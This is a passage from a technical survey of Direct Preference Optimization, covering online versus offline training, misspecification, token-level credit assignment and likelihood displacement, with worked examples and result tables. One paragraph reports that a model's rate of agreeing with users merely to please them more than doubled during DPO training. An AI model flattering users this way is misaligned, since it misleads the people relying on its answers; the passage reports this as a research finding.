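Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses brought the model closer to the preference pairs and helped considerably. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This made DPO as safe as PPO, though still much less helpful. However, it requires the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid.

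Switching from DPO to a reward model and reinforcement learning changes both the data and the training algorithm. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the data by using DPO's loss in both an offline and an online version. The offline version trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The online version trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new preference pair. Both versions used the same starting model, number of gradient steps and other settings.

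With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

This is puzzling because the reward model is trained only on the original pairs, so its labels on new summaries can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if optimization is exact and the policy and reward model can express the same set of rewards (with a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the optimal policy). Fresh samples must therefore help in a way that these idealized conditions leave out.

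Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online DPO outperforms offline DPO. If extra samples made optimization easier, adding more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the win rate. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, they built a narrower dataset from one model's summaries, and a round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy. Weak regularization toward the reference model can't fully explain the gap either, since both versions used the same regularizer.

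### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

The explanation that the tests did not rule out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model scores complete text, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect how each possible beginning is likely to turn out.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A reward model can recognize a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every square to find a route from anywhere. If neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, the same preference pairs will produce a better reward model than policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies.

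The reward models classified held-out preference pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even though both started from the same model and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging summaries is relatively simple.

The explanation also predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan ahead, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To predict that score exactly, a reward model would need the reference summary, and a policy with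 the same information could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this case.

Two-word summaries may also leave any method less room to improve. That objection is weaker for the ROUGE-L test, where another epoch of offline DPO still raised the score slightly. Both tests used small models and a single kind of task, so they support the explanation but don't show whether it holds for larger models or other tasks.

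Shi and colleagues give a statistical version of the argument. Suppose a response has $d$ measurable features but only $k$ of them affect its reward. In a simplified task with two-token responses, a reward model's squared error after $n$ preference pairs can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from having few relevant features because its target for the first token also includes what the reference model is likely to write next, which can depend on all the features.

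The faster rate requires a computationally impractical estimator. The practical estimator has a weaker guarantee, which does not beat DPO's rate when $n$ is large. But when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, they also found that the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did when data were scarce.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The proof that DPO loses no generality doesn't apply to a real network, which can represent only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Each comparison is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the mix of pairs can change which reward DPO finds, even if every label follows the true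 reward.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. Most labels favor A, so DPO increases θ. With β = 2, θ settles near 0.5, which gives A 51%, B 19% and C 31%. B, the best response, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. More data of the same kind would not help. If most pairs compared A with B instead, DPO would lower θ and make B more likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also lower θ, because it optimizes the average reward over all three responses.

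Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers toward differences in reward that would not change RLHF's solution. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but it was reported by the method's inventors, and it doesn't show how often preferences reverse in large models as they do in the example.

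A reward model can also be too limited to represent the true reward, and in that case DPO has the advantage. Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better with unlimited data and exact optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

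Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-large with an online version of DPO, freezing either half of the policy's layers or most of the reward model's. RLHF performed better when only the policy was restricted, and DPO performed better when only the reward model was. The case where only the policy is restricted may be the most relevant to language models, since a policy has the harder function to learn. Shi and colleagues prove that even online DPO can fail to close the gap with RLHF in that case.

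### DPO in current training pipelines

Several openly documented models were trained with DPO before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this order for OLMo 2, whose final training stage rewards correct mathematical answers and compliance with checkable instructions. The Allen Institute for AI kept this order for the model's successor, which it presented in *Olmo 3* (2025).

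OLMo 3's preference data show how far practice has moved from human labels. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about half of the 260,000 pairs have no judge, and a GPT model judged most of the others. In the unjudged pairs, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response, so the pairs can remain useful even when imitating the chosen responses would no longer improve the model.

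*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same kind of pairs to train Instella-MoE, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO lowered the model's benchmark scores, although the same recipe had worked on an ordinary model. The mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks had been set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After the developers switched them off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

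Delta learning also has drawbacks. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the policy may learn superficial differences between the two. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that such pairs underperformed in tests based on OLMo 2 1B's preference data, and recommends a more varied set of generators for this reason. The study of sycophancy found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of agreeing with users merely to please them more than doubled during the DPO stage. The delta-learning pairs raised this rate more than the GPT-judged pairs, and the later reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophantic agreement.

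DPO can also come before reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) first trained its model to imitate a larger one, then ran one epoch of DPO with the implicit reward averaged over length, and then alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Other developers skip DPO. JetBrains's coding model Mellum 2 goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answer to every prompt in its training set. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that using these checks avoids the noise of a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes skipping preference training as common for reasoning and agent work.

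Open-ended writing has no such checker, but reinforcement learning is an alternative to DPO there too. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used it with a publicly available reward model for this part of training, choosing it over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. Using an existing reward model also avoided the work of training one, which removes part of DPO's original advantage in simplicity.

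## What a single verdict on a whole response says about each token

DPO pushes the probability of every token in a response in the same direction, whereas PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token. Any finer credit assignment in DPO has to come from combining many preference pairs.

### One factor for every token

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO gradient for one pair splits into a sum over tokens:

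$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ depends on the margin $u$ between the two complete responses, not on the position $t$. As Wang and colleagues point out, it is therefore the same for every token in a response, with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one.

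Tokens with the same factor can still change in probability by different amounts. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.8 for one at 20%. This difference depends on how predictable the token was, not on whether it was right.

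Suppose the prompt is "Notebooks cost 4 dollars each. Ana buys six and uses a 5-dollar coupon. What does she pay?" The chosen response is "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19" and the rejected one is "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 18". The rejected response has a correct intermediate result and a wrong final price.

The two responses are identical up to the last number. Each token in this shared opening has the same context in both, so it contributes the same gradient to both sums, and the contributions cancel. The pair therefore only raises the log-probability of "19" and lowers that of "18", both with the same factor, which is 0.05 at the start of training with β = 0.1. DPO assigns credit perfectly here because the responses differ only at the error.

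Now suppose the rejected response is "Six notebooks cost 24 dollars, so with the coupon she pays 18". It contains the same correct result and the same mistake, but the wording differs from the first word on, so nothing cancels exactly. DPO lowers the probability of "24" after "Six notebooks cost" with a factor of 0.05, the same factor it applies to "18", "notebooks" and "coupon".

The chosen response still raises the probability of "24" after "6 × 4 =". The network uses the same parameters in both contexts, so some of this increase may carry over to the other phrasing and offset the penalty, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Shared parameters can also reduce the probability of the chosen response itself, which is called likelihood displacement.

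More data can help. If "24" appears in similar contexts in both chosen and rejected answers, but "18" appears mainly in rejected ones, the increases and decreases in the probability of "24" roughly balance, while the probability of "18" keeps falling. How far this averaging can go depends on what DPO learns from the whole dataset.

### Deriving DPO token by token

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss with each token as a separate action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending $a_t$ to $s_t$ gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Each action has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the sum of these rewards over a response.

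Two quantities describe what is still to come. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable expectation, starting from state $s$, of future reward minus the KL penalty. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the corresponding quantity once the next token is fixed as $a$. The Bellman equation links them:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

It says that the worth of a token is its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value is zero once the response has ended. (Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log-probability in $Q^*$. Leaving it out gives the same result with simpler formulas.)

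Choosing one token is now a small version of the problem that DPO's original derivation solved for whole responses, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the implicit reward of a single token:

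$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The difference $Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage, which measures how much the token improves on the prospects before it. When these terms are added up over a response of $T$ tokens, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, leaving only the value at the start:

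$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The starting value depends only on the prompt. It equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the original derivation and cancels in the same way when the model compares two responses. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, with an added interpretation of the individual log-ratios.

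The notebook problem can illustrate ideal credit assignment. Let β = 1, and let an answer with the correct price receive a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. Suppose the reference model computes 6 × 4 as 24 in 80% of its answers and as 26 in the rest. After 24, it writes 19 or 18 with equal probability, and after 26, it never reaches the correct price.

The value is then 0.52 at the start, 0.62 after "24" and 0 after "26". The implicit reward is +0.10 for "24" and −0.52 for "26". After "24", it is +0.38 for "19" and −0.62 for "18". The correct intermediate result, "24", has a positive reward even in the answer with the wrong price. The optimal policy raises its probability from 80% to 88%, whereas a gradient step on the reworded pair would lower it.

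These rewards are relative to what the reference model usually writes. If it wrote the wrong price, 18, 99% of the time after "24", the value at that point would already be close to zero. The reward would then be only −0.02 for writing 18 and +0.98 for writing the right price. Even an exact implicit reward can therefore be close to zero for an obvious error.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove a related result about partial responses. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward of a complete response. Adding up the token rewards as far as position $t$ gives

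$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the expectation runs over the ways the reference model might finish the response. The right-hand side is a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rewards. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. The running total is thus a forecast of the final implicit reward.

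The identity holds for any policy and reference model, however the policy was trained, so it is not evidence that the forecast is good. The forecast is of the reward that the policy itself defines. If that reward is wrong for some possible endings, the token rewards before them will be wrong too.

### Many ways to split the same total

Preferences depend on totals, and the same totals can come from very different token rewards. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state that is zero when the response ends, and define new token rewards as

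$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The added terms telescope, so the total for every response to a prompt changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. All preferences and the optimal policy therefore stay the same. In text generation, any two sets of token rewards that give the same totals differ by shaping, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

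Here are four ways to reward the numbers in the notebook problem:

| Split | "24" | "19" | "18" | Total with 19 | Total with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to the price | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the credit to the intermediate result | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for the intermediate result | −3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO's form at the optimum | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.48 | −0.52 |

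The third split penalizes a correct calculation and gives the wrong price a reward of 3, yet the right answer still leads by 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences.

DPO escapes this ambiguity in principle because its token rewards must come from probabilities, which add up to 1 at every position:

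$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = 1$$

Only one of the possible splits satisfies this condition everywhere. In the table's last row, the two values give 0.5 × e^0.38 + 0.5 × e^−0.62, which is 1. The third row would give about 37. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in DPO's form, so the restriction does not lose generality.

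If Bradley–Terry holds and the network can represent the optimum, unlimited comparisons between all possible responses would determine this split. They would fix the relative rewards of the responses, and hence the optimal probability of each response and each token within it. The data would have to include many continuations from the same point, because the value of "24" depends on how answers containing it compare with answers containing "26".

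Real datasets are much less complete than that. A comparison of two 100-token responses supplies one verdict for 200 log-ratios. A difference of 5 between the responses' log-ratios could come entirely from a wrong number in one response, or from a shift of 0.025 at each of the 200 tokens, and the loss would be the same. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the token-level credits as only weakly identified.

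With finite data, how the verdict is split among tokens depends on how the network generalizes from one text to others. It may learn that wrong prices make an answer worse, or that certain phrases tend to appear in rejected answers. The derivation doesn't determine which it learns.

### Early evidence from summaries

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 at an interview and been offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer from "38k" to "250k" and the position from "entry level" to "management". They then colored each token by its implicit reward.

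The altered tokens stood out, while the rewards of the others changed little. The management position stood out even though it came after the wrong salary, so the first error did not distort the scores of everything that followed. Two further examples, one with an invented knee injury and one with an inserted "iPhone", gave similar results.

This is encouraging because the training labels never marked individual errors. But the evidence is qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues show a few examples with obvious errors that they inserted, and they don't report how often the method misses an error or flags a correct token. They call for a larger study.

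The second test used beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. In the token-level theory, searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching for the highest reward, counting the KL penalty and the value of the final state. Beam search on a DPO model should therefore find better responses.

On 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the ones people had preferred. Five beams improved the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization of the learned reward, which can also happen in RLHF with a separate reward model.

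The gain fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that credit is assigned correctly to individual tokens. Beam search ranks partial responses by their summed log-probabilities, so it can work even if the credit within each one is poorly distributed. The decline with more beams suggests that the implicit reward is reliable only for text fairly close to what the model would normally write.

### Finding the wrong step in a solution

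Mathematics is a stricter test because each step of a solution is right or wrong. The implicit rewards of the tokens in a step add up to a reward for the step. Yuan and colleagues used these sums to build what they call an implicit process reward model, which scores steps but is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each. To test it, they had three models generate many solutions to each problem, scored every solution by its lowest step reward, and kept the highest-scoring one. Versions trained with DPO or one of three other losses all beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels each step by sampling continuations from it. Collecting those step labels took about 39 times as much computation as training on final answers alone. Adding the step labels to the implicit model's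 training did not improve it further.

This shows that step rewards can help to choose among whole solutions. Finding the step where a solution goes wrong is harder, and the benchmark ProcessBench tests it directly. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports these scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on outcome labels, with and without the reference model in the reward:

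| Problems | With reference model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 72.1 | 57.7 |
| MATH (competition) | 46.0 | 42.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.0 | 34.1 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Average | 43.2 | 42.8 |

The implicit reward locates many errors in simple problems but does poorly on harder ones. The evaluators chose the decision threshold using the GSM8K problems, which favors the GSM8K results. Dropping the reference model barely changes the average and improves the scores on the hardest problems, although deriving token rewards as advantages depends on dividing by the reference probabilities.

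Gao and colleagues tested whether the weakness comes from the log-ratio itself or from training only on totals. They kept the log-ratio but trained it at every position, raising its average over every prefix of a solution that ended correctly and lowering it for solutions that didn't. On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method averaged 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for DPO's implicit reward.

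Accuracy at picking the best of several solutions rose much less, from 25.1% to 28.1%, as we would expect if ordinary DPO learns usable totals but distributes them badly across tokens. The labels still covered only final outcomes, so the improvement did not require anyone to mark individual steps.

### Rewards on line breaks

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) inspected DPO's token rewards on grade-school mathematics problems. Line breaks received high rewards in both chosen and rejected answers, while important amounts such as 7 and 133 dollars received little reward. These are individual examples, like the job-offer summary, but they suggest the opposite. The pattern may not be stable either, since *Se-DPO* (2026) finds that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change during training.

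Two properties of DPO may contribute to this. First, if both answers contain the same number of line breaks and every line break has the same reward, those rewards cancel in the margin, so the loss does not discourage them. Second, no probability can exceed 1, so a token's implicit reward cannot exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is small for predictable tokens. If the reference model already gives a correct number 99% probability, that number's reward is at most 0.01β, while the reward for a line break at 30% can be as high as 1.2β.

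Chen and colleagues also measured how useful the rewards are for training. They used three kinds of reward model, all based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. One kind gave a single score to the whole response, another used DPO's token rewards, and the third was their own method, Q-RM. Q-RM learns token scores from the same preference pairs, but it has a separate output for them, so they don't have to double as probabilities for generating text. The table gives the average share of GSM8K and MATH problems solved on the first attempt:

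| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO's token rewards | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM | 52.6% | 53.3% |

DPO's token rewards did slightly better than a single score for the whole response when used with PPO and slightly worse when used with REINFORCE, so scoring each token this way gave no consistent benefit. Training the policy directly with DPO reached 49.0%, higher than either algorithm reached with those token rewards. Q-RM's lead is larger, though its developers ran the comparison.

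Q-RM nonetheless ranked whole responses less accurately than DPO's implicit reward in all four categories of the benchmark RewardBench. High accuracy on preference pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model has assigned credit well within a response.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why DPO may learn superficial patterns. It compares implicit reward models with the explicit ones used in RLHF, starting from the same language models and using the same data and loss. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of a response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

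The analysis examines how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response, holding the internal representations fixed to simplify the mathematics. For an explicit reward model, the change depends only on how similar that response's representation is to those of the pair. Since representations tend to capture meaning, raising the reward of one response should also raise the reward of a paraphrase.

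For an implicit reward, the specific tokens matter as well. Take a token $a$ in the chosen response, where the model's next-token probabilities are $p$, and a token $b$ in the other response, where they are $q$. The similarity of the two contexts is multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "19" a probability of 50%, "nineteen" 40% and one other token 10%. If the chosen response has "19", the coefficient is +0.42 for "19" in the other response but −0.48 for "nineteen". The two tokens mean the same thing, but they compete for probability, so rewarding one can penalize the other.

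Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this effect in a small experiment. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses that agreed and four that disagreed. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

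The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies in ranking pairs of responses:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
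| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the type of task stayed the same. Implicit reward models did better when the models were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the second result, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

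Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. Swamy and colleagues had used the difference between judging and writing to explain why online training produces better policies. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can distinguish right from wrong answers even when the model can't generate the right ones. In their experiment, the model had to recognize a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model generated no valid routes. The difficulty of writing may still limit a DPO policy, but it doesn't explain why its implicit reward is less accurate.

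## Why DPO can lower the probability of good text

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two responses, so the loss can improve while both responses become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as what happens when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the loss improves. Displacement is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

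### A numerical case

Suppose a model considers three answers to the question about the moons of Mars, and a preference pair marks "two moons" as chosen and "three moons" as rejected. The table compares two policies that training might produce:

| | Two moons (chosen) | Three moons (rejected) | No moons | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 73% | 7% | 20% | 0.585 |
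| Policy B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.585 |

Both policies make the chosen answer ten times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But policy B has halved the probability of the correct answer and now usually gives a wrong answer that isn't in the pair.

The same parameters produce all three answers, so a gradient step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the chosen one, "two moons". If the network could adjust each answer independently, a step on this pair would make "two moons" more likely.

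### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain the probability that the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They tested this in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with a single token. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on just one prompt. These are averages over ten runs, at the point where the chosen token had lost the most:

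| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

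When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the probability went mainly to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space before it. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it output "Yes".

Displacement is often harmless on ordinary chat data. *AIPO* (2024) reports that its variant of DPO improved performance even though the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few of the possible responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. When a correct solution loses probability, that probability is therefore likely to go to a wrong one.

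### Why the average log-ratio must fall

Rafailov and colleagues, in the same work that derived DPO token by token, argue that falling likelihoods are to be expected. Their argument rests on an identity for the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

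This KL divergence is an average over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF is an average over the policy's. The divergence is zero at the start of training and positive once the policy has changed, so the average implicit reward has to fall.

But the average log-ratio can fall even when the chosen response becomes more probable. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and the policy moves to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22. The identity applies to the chosen responses only if they are typical of the reference model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, a common step before DPO, makes them typical.

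Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on summaries of Reddit posts fits this account. When the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined. When this step was skipped, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern on mathematical problems, where DPO lowered the log-probability of correct solutions most in a model already fine-tuned on them.

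But fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement even in models that had not gone through it. The identity also doesn't predict which responses will gain probability, so it can't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

### Pairs that differ in few tokens

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) attributes the drop to pairs of nearly identical answers, where the problem lies in the tokens after the first difference. In the notebook example, suppose the preferred answer ends "24 − 5 = 19 dollars" and the rejected one ends "24 − 5 = 18 dollars". The terms for the tokens before "19" and "18" cancel, but those for "dollars" don't, because it follows a different number in each answer. DPO raises the probability of "dollars" after "19" and lowers it after "18".

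Suppose the model gives "dollars" a probability of 95% after "19" in the correct answer and 90% after "18" in the wrong one. The push on a token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so the push on "dollars" is 0.05 upward from the correct answer and 0.10 downward from the wrong one. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the net push is downward, and "dollars" becomes less probable even in the correct answer. In a long solution, this could happen at every token after the error.

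This explanation can't cover the experiments with "No" and "Never", where no tokens follow the difference.

### Pairs with similar internal representations

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the way a language model computes its logits. The network turns the preceding text into a vector, its internal representation, and also has a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the internal representation.

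Suppose each token's vector has only two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). To favor "No" over "Never", DPO moves the internal representation along the difference between their vectors, (0.5, −1), which points away from emphasis but also toward agreement. A step along this direction changes the logits by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1.75 for "Never".

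If "No" starts at 80% and "Yes" and "Never" at 10% each, a step twice as large lowers "No" to 52% and "Never" to 0.5%, and raises "Yes" to 48%. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but nearly all the lost probability goes to the opposite answer. This example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training also changes them, which pushes the chosen token's probability up, so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is larger.

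For longer responses, the representations at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the internal representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected response:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

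The first term measures how closely the two responses' representations align, and the second subtracts the chosen response's alignment with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but the score sets them all to 1 because most turned out to be positive.

Razin and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then taking 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. They trained a model with DPO on each group separately. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Ranking the same data by edit distance, the similarity measure Pal and colleagues suggested, did not predict displacement. But chat datasets may contain few pairs that differ in only a token or two, so this result doesn't rule out Pal and colleagues'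 mechanism for such pairs.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

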